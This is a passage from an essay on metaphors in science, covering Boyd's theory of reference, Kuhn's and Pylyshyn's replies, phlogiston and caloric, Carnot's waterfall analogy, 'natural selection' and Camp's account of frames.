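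Scientists can also begin an investigation with a theory-constitutive metaphor. In a passage quoted in *Patterns in Nature* (Bond, 2004), Boyd says that they introduce such terms guided by an "informed estimate" of what they are looking for. A psychologist who speaks of encoding is guessing that something in the brain resembles what happens when a computer records data, and she designs experiments on that basis. If the experiments keep producing new knowledge, Boyd concludes that her term probably refers to something real. If they do not, the term may refer to nothing, as "vital force" did. Critics have questioned the inference from a theory's success to the reality of what its terms describe, because some successful theories had central terms that referred to nothing.

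### Kinds as clusters of properties

Some kinds have simple definitions. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons. Memory probably has no comparable definition, and biological species don't have one either. Cats typically have four legs, fur and retractable claws, but a three-legged or hairless cat is still a cat.

Boyd argues that such kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causes. Cats resemble one another because they share ancestors, interbreed and develop in similar ways. A given cat may lack some of the usual features, but these processes keep most of them together in most cats. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, borrowing "homeostatic" from physiology, where it describes how a body keeps its temperature steady. The term is also a metaphor, though he gives a literal account of what it means.

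The philosopher Ian Hacking objected that clusters are human inventions, because they depend on family resemblance and what puts things into a family is "not nature but people in ...". Boyd replied that people cannot choose the members of a cluster freely if they want to explain and predict things with it. We could invent a word for cats born on Tuesdays, but knowing that a cat belongs to this group would tell us only which day of the week it was born. Knowing that an animal is a cat tells us what it eats, how long it is likely to live and which diseases it can catch. Boyd's reply is convincing for kinds like cats, but Hacking's worry is more serious for kinds of people, who may change their behaviour in response to how others classify them.

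The idea of clusters may limit how far scientists can explicate a metaphor. In the 1993 edition of his essay, Boyd says that the properties in a cluster may vary from place to place and may be infinite in number. If so, nobody could write out a complete definition, and some successful metaphors will never have a full literal replacement. Bond objects that we then need to know what a fully explicated metaphor would be and how to recognise one. Boyd has no general test for this, but scientists can still judge individual likenesses, and for most purposes it is enough to know which have held up so far.

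### One term for two things

Epistemic access comes in degrees, so a term may give people access to more than one thing at once. The philosopher Hartry Field had argued in 1973 that this is true of Newton's word "mass". Modern physicists can distinguish an object's proper mass m, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which grows with its speed v:

m_rel = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

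where c is the speed of light. Newton believed both that momentum is mass times velocity and that an object's mass does not depend on how fast it moves. The first is true of relativistic mass and the second of proper mass. For an object moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, the two quantities differ by a quarter. For a satellite in low orbit they differ by about three parts in ten billion, so Newton had no reason to separate them. Field concluded that "mass" referred partially to each.

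Boyd accepted this idea and applied it to theory-constitutive metaphors. Scientists who use one may be referring to two or more things without realising it. As they learn more, they find that some of what they say is true only of one thing and some only of another, and they introduce separate terms. Boyd calls this process denotational refinement. On his account, it is a normal part of research, and the need to split an early term does not mean that the term referred to nothing.

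### How psychologists worked out "memory store"

People compared memory to a store long before there were computers. Plato likened it to a wax tablet and to a cage full of birds, and Augustine to a great storehouse. In his 1945 design for an electronic computer, John von Neumann called the part that holds data and instructions its "memory" and compared the machine's parts to neurons. So some of the computing terms that psychologists later adopted had originally come from the study of people.

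The psychologists Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin made the comparison explicit in 1968. They compared the fixed structure of human memory to a computer's hardware and built-in programs, and a person's own strategies, such as repeating a telephone number, to programs that a user can write. Their theory had a short-term store and a long-term store. By then researchers had begun to test particular similarities.

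The comparison with computers raised the question of how much human memory can hold. Engineers measure a computer's memory in bits, and an item picked from n equally likely possibilities carries log₂ n bits. A binary digit carries one bit, and a word from a list of a thousand carries about ten. In 1956 George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back about nine binary digits but also about five short words. Nine digits carry nine bits and five words carry about fifty, so immediate memory does not have a fixed capacity in bits. Miller proposed that it holds a limited number of "chunks", which are units already familiar to the person. The comparison had suggested that memory has a measurable capacity, but bits turned out to be the wrong unit.

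Another question was how people search the store. In 1966 Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then a test digit, and timed how long they took to say whether it had been on the list. For a list of s digits, the average time in milliseconds was close to

397 + 38s

A computer program that compares the test digit with each stored digit in turn would produce a straight line like this. A program that stopped when it found a match would need only (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average to answer "yes", so the "yes" times should rise half as steeply as the "no" times. Sternberg found that they rose equally steeply, and he inferred that people check the whole list every time. But James Townsend later showed that a system that compares all the digits at once can produce the same lines, if each comparison takes longer when there are more digits to compare. So the data did not show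 whether human memory resembles a step-by-step program in this respect.

Human memory also turned out to be unlike a computer file, which normally stays the same when someone reads it or asks about it. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" or "hit" each other. A week later they asked whether the students had seen any broken glass, though the film had shown none. Of the fifty students who had read "smashed", sixteen said yes, compared with seven of the fifty who had read "hit". The wording of the question had affected what people later reported remembering.

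Other experiments led researchers to divide the store. People who try to recall a list of words in any order usually do best with those at the beginning and the end. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz made some people count for thirty seconds before recalling the list. This removed the advantage for the last words but not for the first. Patients with brain damage gave further evidence. Henry Molaison, who had an operation for epilepsy in 1953, could still repeat a short string of digits but formed almost no new lasting memories of events. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient with the reverse problem. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal.

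On Boyd's account, "memory store" had referred partially to at least two systems. "The store loses its contents within a minute unless we rehearse them" is true of short-term memory, and "the store keeps things for decades" is true of long-term memory. Researchers then divided each of these again. Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days without remembering that he had practised, so learning a skill seems to depend on something other than what he had lost. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch found that people could reason while holding six digits in mind, more slowly but with few extra mistakes. This would be surprising if both tasks relied on a single small store, so they replaced that store with a "working memory" that has several parts.

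It is uncertain how much credit the metaphor deserves for these discoveries. Computers in the 1960s had a small, fast memory and a much larger, slower one on tape or disk, which made it natural to divide human memory into two stores. But William James had already distinguished primary from secondary memory in 1890, and the evidence for the split came from recall experiments and patients, as Hempel would have expected. The computer vocabulary let researchers ask about capacity, search and retrieval before they had a literal theory.

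Psychologists still say that people encode, store and retrieve information, and they now use the words as technical terms. They know that a conventional computer is a poor guide to the brain in some respects. It keeps its memory apart from its processor, whereas long-term memories in the brain appear to depend on changes in connections among the neurons that also do the processing. Boyd could count the discovery of this difference as a success for explication, because psychologists had to use the comparison to find out something about memory before they could discover that it fails here.

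### Boyd and Hesse on what makes a metaphor succeed

Boyd and Hesse both built on Black, and both thought that metaphors in science can state truths. According to Di Filippo and Ponisio, Boyd and Hesse disagree about where truth and reference come from. For Hesse, people describe the world through a network of words and classifications that they project onto what they observe. For Boyd, the world already has a causal structure, and scientists gradually fit their words to it.

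Hesse and Boyd would give different explanations of why biologists stopped calling whales fish. Hesse would say the new classification fits better with everything else we believe. Boyd would say it fits better because whales, cows and dogs share ancestors, and so share many other features. Someone who classes whales with cows can correctly predict that a whale has a four-chambered heart and breathes with lungs. Boyd's account is stronger on this point, because the coherence of our beliefs would not by itself explain why such predictions keep turning out to be true.

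Di Filippo and Ponisio describe Hesse as a moderate realist, who believed that the world has a real structure but that scientific language captures it only by analogy. She judged a model by how well it works in dealing with the world. Boyd, by contrast, held that a statement is true if it corresponds to how things are, and he treated practical success as evidence of its truth.

The disagreement affects how we describe changes in science. For Hesse, the kinetic theory changed what "temperature" means, including what it refers to. Boyd can say that the word referred to the same quantity before and after, and that physicists learned more about it. This makes it easier to see how the new theory could correct the old one, since both were about the same thing. Hesse's view makes it easier to see how scientists understand a new theory before they know whether it is true, because they already know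 how to use words such as "particle" and "store" and can extend them to new cases. Boyd needs to explain this too, since a research community must be able to work with a metaphor for years before it can tell whether the metaphor refers to anything.

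## Do such metaphors pick out real features of the world?

Boyd thought that scientists can use a metaphor to refer to something real before they can define it. Thomas Kuhn and Zenon Pylyshyn, replying in the same volume, both doubted parts of this claim. A further difficulty is that scientists have sometimes worked productively for decades with words that turned out to refer to nothing.

### Kuhn on planets, water and mass

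In *Metaphor in science*, Kuhn agreed with much of Boyd's essay. He too started from Black's work on metaphor and the causal theory of reference, and he accepted that a metaphor need not come with a list of similarities. But he thought Boyd had overlooked a "metaphorlike process" by which people learn ordinary scientific terms.

A child who learns the word "game" from tennis and American football looks for what the two share, much as a reader of "man is a wolf" looks for what men and wolves share. She will then class soccer as a game more readily than fencing. It also helps her to hear that wars are not games, however much they resemble them. Kuhn thought that students learn scientific terms from sets of examples in the same way. Pointing once at Richard Boyd is enough to teach someone who "Richard Boyd" is, but a student who is shown the moving needle of a galvanometer, an instrument that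 detects electric current, needs several other examples to learn "electric charge", along with cases where the term does not apply.

If examples fix what a term refers to, its reference can change when the examples do. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the earth at the centre and counted seven planets: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Followers of Copernicus dropped the sun and the moon and added the earth. "Mars" still referred to the same body, but "planet" now referred to a different collection. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, reports that Kuhn therefore found it incoherent to say that planets go around the earth in Ptolemy's system and around the sun in Copernicus's.

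Kuhn concluded that nature has no ready-made divisions for scientists to find. In a passage quoted by Bond, he said that another language might have "cut up the world in another way". He accepted that later theories solve more problems than earlier ones, but not that they come closer to nature's own categories.

Boyd's best reply is that some groupings support far more predictions than others. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a law connecting the time T that a planet takes to go around the sun, in years, with its average distance a from the sun, in multiples of the earth's distance:

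T² = a³

Mars is 1.52 times as far from the sun as the earth is, so by Kepler's third law its year should last about 1.9 of ours, and it does. No such law covers Ptolemy's seven planets. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers worked out that it is about 19.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is, which gives it a year of 84 of ours. In 1865 it completed its first circuit since the discovery, and that date did not depend on what astronomers chose to call a planet.

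The older grouping also had a basis, since all seven of Ptolemy's planets stay within a narrow band of the sky, which helps in finding them. Bond allows for this with a middle position based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of patterns. On that account, a pattern is real if it lets people describe data more briefly than by listing every item, and people with different interests may find different patterns in the same data. Bond's position accepts Kuhn's point that nature does not determine a single vocabulary, without accepting that scientists make the world fit their words.

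Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, extended his criticism to Putnam's claim that the word "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750. H₂O can also be ice or steam, but chemists in 1750 thought water was essentially liquid, so a modern chemist has to mention liquidity as well to pick out what they meant. If a kind needs two defining properties, Kuhn asked, why not three or four? He admitted that the causal theory comes close to working for gold, since having atomic number 79 is enough to pick it out. Kuukkanen thinks this criticism of Putnam succeeds, because being H₂O may be necessary for being water but is not sufficient. The criticism applies less to Boyd's view, since his clusters of properties never depended on a single defining property.

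Kuhn also explained why scientific terms tend to change in groups. Newton's physics contains two laws about mass, one for how a force F accelerates a body and one for how bodies at a distance r attract each other:

F = ma

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

A student may use the law of motion to measure mass. If a pull of 10 newtons makes a body accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, its mass is 5 kilograms. She can then find out by observation that the law of gravity holds. Another student may use the law of gravity instead. If the earth pulls on a body five times as hard as on a standard kilogram, the body's mass is 5 kilograms. He can then find out by observation that the law of motion holds.

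The two students agree about everything until a prediction fails. Then she will be more willing to revise the law of gravity, and he will be more willing to revise the law of motion. In 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity because the moon's orbit seemed to rotate twice as fast as Newton's theory implied, but he later found an error in his own calculation. Kuhn thought that if scientists have to revise both laws together, as they did with Einstein, they must also change what "mass" means, often by extending words metaphorically. Boyd can accept this because he had already adopted Field's view that Newton's word "mass" referred partially to two quantities.

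Kuhn also complained that Boyd had weakened the connection between words and things by putting less weight on the original act of naming. Cummiskey replies that scientists do not need a naming ceremony, because they keep encountering the effects of whatever they are investigating, usually through instruments. This is a good answer, but it still leaves open which of an effect's many causes a term refers to.

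### Is the brain literally a computer?

Boyd's account of reference itself relies on metaphors, such as the idea that scientists try to "cut the world at its joints". In *Metaphorical imprecision and the "top-down" research strategy*, Pylyshyn (1993) found Boyd's metaphors enlightening but was not persuaded by all of his conclusions. He wrote that where people disagree, "aiming at" is no substitute for detailed argument.

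Scientists can intend a metaphor to refer to something real without its doing so. A psychologist who speaks of "encoding" may intend to refer to some process in the brain, but a medium who speaks of "spirit energy" also intends to refer to something. Boyd would agree that only the results of research can show whether a metaphor refers to anything. But then the metaphor's role is only to suggest what to investigate.

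Pylyshyn also considered a change of language to be only part of a larger change in how people think, and he found that larger change as mysterious as it was in Socrates' time. A young child may say that there is more juice after someone pours it from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. A few years later she knows that the amount is the same. She used the word "more" at both ages, so learning a new word cannot explain the change. Boyd's theory does not explain it either, but he only set out to explain how scientific words refer.

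Pylyshyn thought that some imprecision is useful in psychology, as long as it is referential and not logical. Researchers may not know what in the brain a term refers to, but it should be clear what follows from their claims. In Sternberg's memory experiments, for example, nobody could say where in the brain a search through a list would take place, but the hypothesis of a step-by-step search predicted a definite pattern of response times. Pylyshyn's view is compatible with Boyd's account of reference.

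Pylyshyn's main disagreement with Boyd was about computation. Pylyshyn held that the term "applies just as literally to mental activity" as to digital computers. He used it to mean the use of rules to transform symbols that stand for something. A machine or a person with a pencil can add 47 and 38 this way, for example, by adding 7 and 8, writing 5, carrying 1, and so on. Pylyshyn thought that our minds work by steps of this kind, in which case "thought is computation" is an ordinary scientific hypothesis.

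Finley (2025), in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, argues that the claim "the brain is a computer" is weak if taken literally, and that any stronger version is metaphorical. If a computer is any physical device that turns inputs into outputs by some procedure, the brain is one. On a loose enough definition, a thermometer is one too, and the claim tells psychologists very little.

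If "computer" means the kind of machine on our desks, psychologists can draw much more from the comparison. Such a machine has a central processor, a working memory and a hard drive, and it stores the number 5 as the binary digits 101. But brains are not literally like this. Finley points out that patterns of neural activity represent things only approximately, whereas a computer can recover 5 exactly from 101.

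Pylyshyn's definition seems to fall between these two. A thermometer does not transform symbols according to rules, and a person can do so without a hard drive. Finley objects that definitions of this sort merely select the features of computers that happen to fit the brain. If so, using them to explain how the brain works is circular. But Turing defined computation before electronic digital computers existed, and his definition was not a theory of the brain. It covers people who calculate on paper. The claim that we also recognise a face or catch a ball by following rules for symbols goes substantially further.

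Pylyshyn's claim can be both literal and informative, though it may be false. Finley defends embodied cognition, the view that the processes we use to perceive and move are directly involved in thinking. She cites experiments in which phrases like "she grasped the idea" activated brain areas that control movement. If this activity is part of understanding the phrase and not just a side effect, understanding involves more than manipulating abstract symbols.

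If Pylyshyn is right, Boyd loses his best-known example of a theory-constitutive metaphor, though he keeps "memory store" and his general view.

Finley agrees with Boyd that most claims of this kind are metaphors, but she thinks they bias psychologists. In one experiment she describes, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave two groups of people the same crime statistics for an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a beast tended to favour catching and jailing criminals, while those who read that it was a virus were more likely to favour measures such as improving schools and reducing poverty. Finley suggests that computer metaphors similarly make computational theories of the mind seem more plausible than their rivals.

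She admits that there has been very little research on the effects of computer metaphors themselves. But if she is right, psychologists' use of the computer vocabulary for decades is weak evidence that its terms refer to anything. Boyd would need to rely on tests that the metaphor could have failed. Psychologists have run some, as when Miller found that immediate memory does not have a fixed capacity in bits.

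### Phlogiston and failed reference

In the eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escapes from things as they burn. They thought a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. They also knew that heating the ash of a metal with charcoal often turns it back into metal. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so they took it to be rich in phlogiston, which it passed on to the ash. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected a gas, now called oxygen, in which candles burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained very little phlogiston and so could absorb a lot.

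Metals gain weight when they burn, which was a problem for the phlogiston theory. For example, 24 grams of magnesium produce about 40 grams of ash. Lavoisier explained this by proposing that the metal combines with part of the air, and chemists gradually gave up phlogiston. The theory had guided research and even helped Priestley make an important discovery, although its central term referred to nothing. So guiding research is not enough to show that a metaphor refers to something real.

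Boyd had allowed that a term such as "vital force" may turn out to refer to nothing. Phlogiston is a harder case for him, because chemists who used the word did learn about real things. It is harder still for a simple causal theory like Michael Devitt's, in which a theoretical term refers to whatever aspects of reality prompted its use. Oxygen prompted chemists to talk about phlogiston, so "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen. Devitt suggested counting only "appropriate" aspects, but Cummiskey objects that this doesn't help without an account of what makes an aspect appropriate. Something always prompts the use of a term, so without that account no term could fail to refer.

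Cummiskey therefore combines the causal theory with a description taken from the metaphor that scientists use to introduce the term. A general category such as "a new substance involved in burning" would not be enough, because oxygen fits it. The metaphor adds that the substance leaves the burning object, whereas oxygen combines with it.

A strict definition would be too narrow in other cases. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an aether that was like a liquid in some ways but was not literally a liquid, and they could not yet say how far the likeness went. A metaphor can leave this open while still ruling some things out. Cummiskey gives four conditions for being justified in believing that a theoretical term refers:

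- Scientists have a causal link to the thing, usually through instruments.
- A theory-constitutive metaphor indicates what sort of thing it is.
- Research based on the metaphor accounts for what scientists observe.
- Researchers succeed in working out the metaphor, and so learn more about the nature of the thing itself.

The last two conditions can come apart, as they did for caloric. If heat is a fluid that passes from hot things to cold ones without any loss, then mixing m₁ kilograms of water at temperature T₁ with m₂ kilograms at T₂ should give a temperature of

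T = (m₁T₁ + m₂T₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

The caloric theory treated heat as a fluid whose total amount never changes. One kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with three at 20 °C should therefore end up at 35 °C, which is almost exactly right. But friction can keep producing heat as long as the rubbing continues, so heat cannot be such a fluid. Cummiskey says that the caloric theory had "phenomenal success", meaning that it accounted for observations, but that physicists did not learn more and more from it about what caloric was. The kinetic theory also accounted for observations, and it led physicists to learn more and more about molecular motion.

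Cummiskey's theory rules out the idea that a term refers to whatever caused people to use it. On his theory, we can be wrong about many properties of the thing a theoretical term refers to, but not completely wrong about it. The theory also helps him answer the pessimistic meta-induction, the argument that the central terms of our theories probably refer to nothing because those of many successful past theories turned out to refer to nothing. Cummiskey replies that we should count only theories that met all four conditions, and he doubts that many of those have failed.

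Cummiskey does not examine every case on the philosopher Larry Laudan's list of failed theories, so his claim remains a plausible conjecture. It is also unclear how close a likeness has to be. Chemists now say that magnesium loses electrons when it burns, so something does leave the metal. One could argue that "phlogiston" was a first, confused attempt to refer to electrons. Cummiskey could reply that chemists did not discover electrons by working out the idea of phlogiston, but he accepts that some cases have no definite answer.

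### What is left without Boyd's theory of reference

Cummiskey keeps theory-constitutive metaphors without using epistemic access, which shows that one can reject Boyd's theory of reference without rejecting the rest of his account. Scientists can still rely on a metaphor where they have no literal wording, and a research community can still explicate it. Even someone who thinks "memory store" never referred to anything can accept that psychologists got their questions about capacity and retrieval from it.

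Other parts of Boyd's account do depend on reference. He described the division of memory into short-term and long-term systems as a discovery about what "memory store" had partially referred to all along. Without reference, we can say only that psychologists replaced one term with two. Boyd also loses his explanation that predictions succeed because scientists' categories have come to fit real causes. Bond thinks Kuhn's alternative, which relies heavily on how scientific communities work, is unsatisfactory.

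Whether scientific terms refer also matters to Hesse, since an explanation cannot be literally true if its central term refers to nothing. But one can reject Boyd's theory of reference and still hold that such terms refer. Without any general theory of how words refer, biologists learned from breeding experiments and the study of DNA that genes are real, and chemists learned by weighing what they burned that phlogiston does not exist.

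## How can one tell a useful scientific metaphor from a misleading one?

Chemists relied on phlogiston for most of the eighteenth century before they learned that it does not exist. Researchers may be able to spot a misleading metaphor sooner by examining how they match its source with its target, which European scholars did very differently before and after about 1600.

### How the alchemists used likeness

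In *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, Gentner and Jeziorski compared the alchemists with later scientists such as Robert Boyle and Sadi Carnot. Alchemists were active from about 300 BC until the seventeenth century. They tried to turn cheap metals into gold, and they took a likeness between two things as a sign of a real connection. Many of them paired each of the seven metals they knew with a planet and a colour, counting the sun and moon as planets. Five of the pairings show how they reasoned:

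| Planet | Metal | Colour | What connected the planet with the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Gold | Yellow | The sun looks yellow |
| Moon | Silver | White | The moon looks white |
| Jupiter | Tin | Blue | The god Jupiter ruled the sky, which is blue |
| Mars | Iron | Red | The planet looks red, and Mars was the god of war, which brings bloodshed |
| Saturn | Lead | Black | Saturn was the lord of death, death resembles night, and night is black |

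The reason for the pairing changes from row to row, and alchemists thought that any further link made a pairing stronger. Saturn also suited lead because the planet moves slowly and the metal is heavy. With enough steps one can connect almost any two things, so nothing could count against a pairing. The pairings also did not help with anything new. When European chemists began to study platinum around 1750, they had no eighth planet from which to infer its properties.

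Alchemists also divided the source of an analogy differently to suit the occasion. A Greek manuscript from the tenth or eleventh century compares an egg to the four elements, with the shell as earth, the white as water and the oily part as fire. It matches the yolk with a sulphate and leaves out air. The same passage then compares the egg to a living body, where the white and the yolk are both flesh. Later alchemists, who believed in three principles instead of four elements, divided the egg into three parts.

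Some people reasoned from written symbols. In 1727 Herman Boerhaave considered the sign for copper, a circle with a cross attached. The circle stood for perfection, and so for gold, and the cross stood for something corrosive. He inferred that copper is gold on the inside, mixed with corrosive matter, even though people had invented the sign.

### Criteria for a sound analogy

Gentner and Jeziorski list six principles that modern scientists tacitly follow:

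- Consistent matching: each thing in the source corresponds to just one thing in the target, and relations between things match as well.
- Focus on relations: someone who hears that a cell is like a factory infers that it takes in materials and makes products, not that it contains bricks.
- Linked relations: relations that form a connected system, for example of causes and effects, count for more than isolated ones.
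- No extraneous associations: a further connection between source and target does not improve the analogy. The sun and its planets consist of atoms, but that does not make an atom more like the solar system.
- No mixing of sources: the system that scientists carry over should come from a single source.
- Likeness is not causation: the fact that two things are alike gives no reason to think that one acts on the other.

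Boyle's work shows that these rules allow plenty of imagination. In a 1690 book, he argued that tiny moving particles can have large effects. He described ants carrying off a heap of eggs far too heavy for a few of them, which they managed because nearly every egg had its own ant. He also described wind stripping the leaves from an autumn tree, and a flame whose particles get inside a knife blade and heat it. Boyle kept these comparisons separate, but they share a structure in which many small things penetrate a large one and make up in number for what they lack in size.

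Gentner and Jeziorski consider other explanations for the difference. Alchemists wanted to keep their recipes secret, hoped to purify their souls along with their metals, and knew little chemistry. Lack of knowledge may explain why they relied on surface features such as colour, but not why they tolerated inconsistent matching. Gentner and Jeziorski also point out that between about 1570 and 1640 scholars argued openly about the proper use of likeness. Johannes Kepler wrote in 1608 that he too played with symbols, but that "nothing is proved by symbols" unless one can show how things are connected and why.

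The comparison is somewhat unfair, since it sets famous successes beside obscure failures. Kepler's own work also undermines it. In 1619 he matched the planets' speeds with musical intervals. For example, Saturn's slowest and fastest apparent motions, as seen from the sun, are roughly in the ratio 4 to 5, a major third. He used measured quantities, as his own rule required, yet astronomers have found no musical principle behind the planets' speeds.

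Gentner and Jeziorski acknowledge that their six principles test whether an analogy is sound, not whether its conclusions are true. The principles also have exceptions. Van der Waals combined the analogy of colliding balls with the forces in liquids, but the two did not conflict because he gave each its own term in his equation.

### Carnot's waterfall

Carnot's comparison between a heat engine and falling water meets all six criteria, although it includes the false premise that heat is a fluid. He first noted that a given fall of water can supply only a limited amount of work, whatever machine it drives, and he held that the same is true of heat, whatever substance the engine uses.

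He then considered what sets the limit. For water, it is the quantity of water and the height of the fall. For heat, it is the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature, which he called "the height of its fall". So far he was matching things he already believed about both subjects.

Finally, he used the comparison to ask a new question. The work that water can do is exactly proportional to the height of the fall, but Carnot did not assume that the same holds for caloric. He asked whether caloric falling from 100 to 50 degrees supplies as much work as caloric falling from 50 to 0, and concluded that the lower fall yields more, although he relied on doubtful measurements. The modern formula gives the same result. Of 100 joules taken in at 100 °C, an engine can turn at most 13.4 into work by the first fall, and of 100 joules taken in at 50 °C, at most 15.5 by the second.

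| Falling water | Carnot's counterpart | Is the counterpart true? |
|---|---|---|
| A wheel needs a difference in level | An engine needs a difference in temperature | Yes |
| There is a most that any wheel can get from a given fall | There is a most that any engine can get from given heat and temperatures | Yes |
| Twice the water can do twice the work | Twice the heat can do twice the work | Yes, between the same two temperatures |
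| Equal drops yield equal work at any height | Equal drops in temperature yield equal work at any temperature | No, and Carnot left this open |
| All the water that reaches the wheel leaves it | All the heat that enters the engine leaves it | No, since some of it becomes work |
| Water is a substance | Heat is a substance | No |

The true statements led to a surprising prediction. Water expands by about nine per cent when it freezes, and can lift a weight. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson saw that if water froze at the same temperature with or without a load, it could provide work without any difference in temperature, like a mill wheel turning where there is no drop. He inferred that pressure must lower the freezing point, by about 0.0075 °C for each atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed this by experiment the next year.

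### Why the result outlived the fluid

Carnot's argument for his limit uses a reversible engine, which can also run backward, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one, as a pump can return water to the top of a fall. Suppose the bodies are at 500 K and 300 K, and a reversible engine turns 40 of every 100 joules of heat into work. Could another engine turn 50 into work?

If heat were a fluid, both engines would pass all 100 joules to the cold body. The better engine could then run the reversible one backward, using 40 joules of work to return the 100 joules to the hot body. Both bodies would be as they were, and 10 joules of work would have come from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one.

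In the 1840s James Joule and others showed that heat and work can turn into each other, which undermined this argument. An engine that takes 100 joules from the hot body and turns 50 into work passes only 50 to the cold body. The reversible engine, running backward, takes 60 joules from the cold body, adds 40 joules of work and delivers 100 to the hot one. The hot body ends with the energy it started with, the cold body has lost 10 joules, and 10 joules of work are left over. The extra work comes from the energy the cold body lost, so no energy has been created.

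But an engine like this could drive a ship with heat from the sea alone. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson adopted principles that rule this out, and Carnot's conclusion followed again. They changed one premise and kept the idea of running the best engine backward. For 500 K and 300 K, the modern formula gives

1 − T₂/T₁ = 1 − 300/500 = 0.4

No engine that works between 500 K and 300 K can turn more than 40 per cent of the heat it takes in into work, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

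Heat divided by temperature, which Clausius later called entropy, passes through a reversible engine without loss, as water passes a wheel. If the engine takes in 100 joules at 500 K and gives out 60 joules at 300 K, the entropy is 0.2 joules per kelvin in both cases. Multiplying 0.2 by the drop of 200 kelvins gives the 40 joules of work, just as multiplying the weight of water by its drop gives the work that water can do. In 1911 the physicist Hugh Callendar argued that Carnot's caloric was really entropy. This goes too far, because friction creates entropy and Carnot thought that nothing could create caloric, but it helps explain why comparing a heat engine to a water wheel worked so well.

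### Does "natural selection" imply a chooser?

In July 1866 Alfred Russel Wallace wrote to Darwin that the term "natural selection" kept misleading intelligent readers. The French philosopher Paul Janet, for example, thought that Darwin had overlooked the need for thought and direction in selecting. Wallace added that, even if one personifies nature, it does not so much select the best variations as exterminate the worst.

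Darwin replied that he saw the advantages of Spencer's "survival of the fittest", but that it was awkward as the subject of a verb. He also valued the connection between natural selection and what breeders do. He had already answered the general complaint in the 1861 edition of the *Origin*. He wrote that nobody objects when an author speaks of gravity as ruling the planets, and that people would forget such superficial objections once they got used to the term.

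Biologists can calculate the consequences of Wallace's point about extermination. Suppose that a breeder mates only the top 2 per cent of a large flock for some trait, such as beak length, while a hard winter kills the bottom 10 per cent of a wild flock. If the trait follows a bell curve, the breeder's parents are about 2.4 standard deviations above their flock's average, and the wild survivors only about 0.2. If offspring inherit half of that advantage, the breeder's flock changes about twelve times as fast as the wild one. Someone who applied the speed of breeding to nature, along with its lesson about small differences, would greatly overestimate how fast wild populations change.

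Darwin drew a prediction from a point where the comparison fails. Breeders choose traits that suit themselves, so dairy cows give far more milk than their calves need. If nobody is choosing in the wild, no species should have a feature that evolved solely for the good of another. Darwin wrote that one proven case would "annihilate" his theory. People who thought that a benevolent creator had designed each species had no reason to expect such features to be absent.

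So the term was useful to biologists who knew where it fails and misleading to readers who did not. *Metaphors in arts and science* (Veit and Ney, 2021) reports that Richard Dawkins came to regret the title *The Selfish Gene* because many people concluded from it that altruism does not exist, although the metaphor also influenced research. Metaphors can mislead specialists too. The Royal Society of Biology's *Master your metaphors* describes how the word "cell", taken from the cells of a honeycomb, helped nineteenth-century researchers recognise the units of living things, but also led to disputes because many of these units have no rigid wall.

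### Frames that guide attention

A metaphor can mislead people without anyone asserting anything false. Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, explains this using the idea of a frame, which is a slogan, diagram, metaphor or similar device that people use to organise their thinking about a subject. A frame affects which features they notice (prominence) and which they use to explain the others (centrality). For example, zoologists might notice white patches on a fox's fur without considering them important. The patches became central when breeding experiments linked the loss of pigment with hormonal changes that make foxes tamer.

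Camp thinks that someone using a frame must actually notice and connect things in the way the frame calls for, which is not the same as believing a statement.

One of her examples is a dispute over how early humans came to use tools. Both sides accept that men hunted and women gathered. One side treats hunting as central and concentrates on stone weapons, while the other treats gathering as central and concentrates on digging sticks and reeds for carrying food. Each side can explain most of the evidence and treat the rest as marginal, so it is hard to settle the dispute by pointing to a fact. But we can still ask whether a frame directs attention for a bad reason. Stone survives for a million years and sticks usually rot, so stone tools would dominate the record even if early humans mostly used wood.

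Camp argues that vague metaphors are useful early on, when nobody understands the target well enough to match it precisely, whereas Gentner and Jeziorski regard them as inferior to analogies. When biologists first compared genes to a code, the ideas of coding and computing were still developing too. Biologists and the engineers who worked on complex machines borrowed ideas from each other, and neither group could have started if it had insisted on consistent matching.

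Like Boyd, Camp expects researchers to make a vague metaphor more precise by testing it. *Cognitive-methodological functions of metaphors* (Hetmański, 2021) quotes a similar remark by Black, that perhaps every science must "begin with metaphor and end with algebra". Sometimes researchers drop the metaphor instead, as with the picture of evolution as climbing a ladder. Tapeworms, for example, have lost the gut their ancestors had, which makes no sense as a step up or down.

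Camp's defence of vagueness is reasonable as long as researchers are reducing the vagueness. Without that condition, the defence would also excuse the alchemists, who left their comparisons vague for centuries.

### Levy on understanding

A metaphor may be useful to scientists without explaining anything. The philosopher Arnon Levy argues in *Metaphor and scientific explanation* (2020) that metaphors can explain. According to Raguž's *Znanstvene metafore* (2024), Levy thinks philosophers reject this idea because they start from mistaken assumptions about explanation. He thinks they should judge an explanation by how much it improves our understanding of its subject. Metaphors can improve our understanding, so in his view they can explain.

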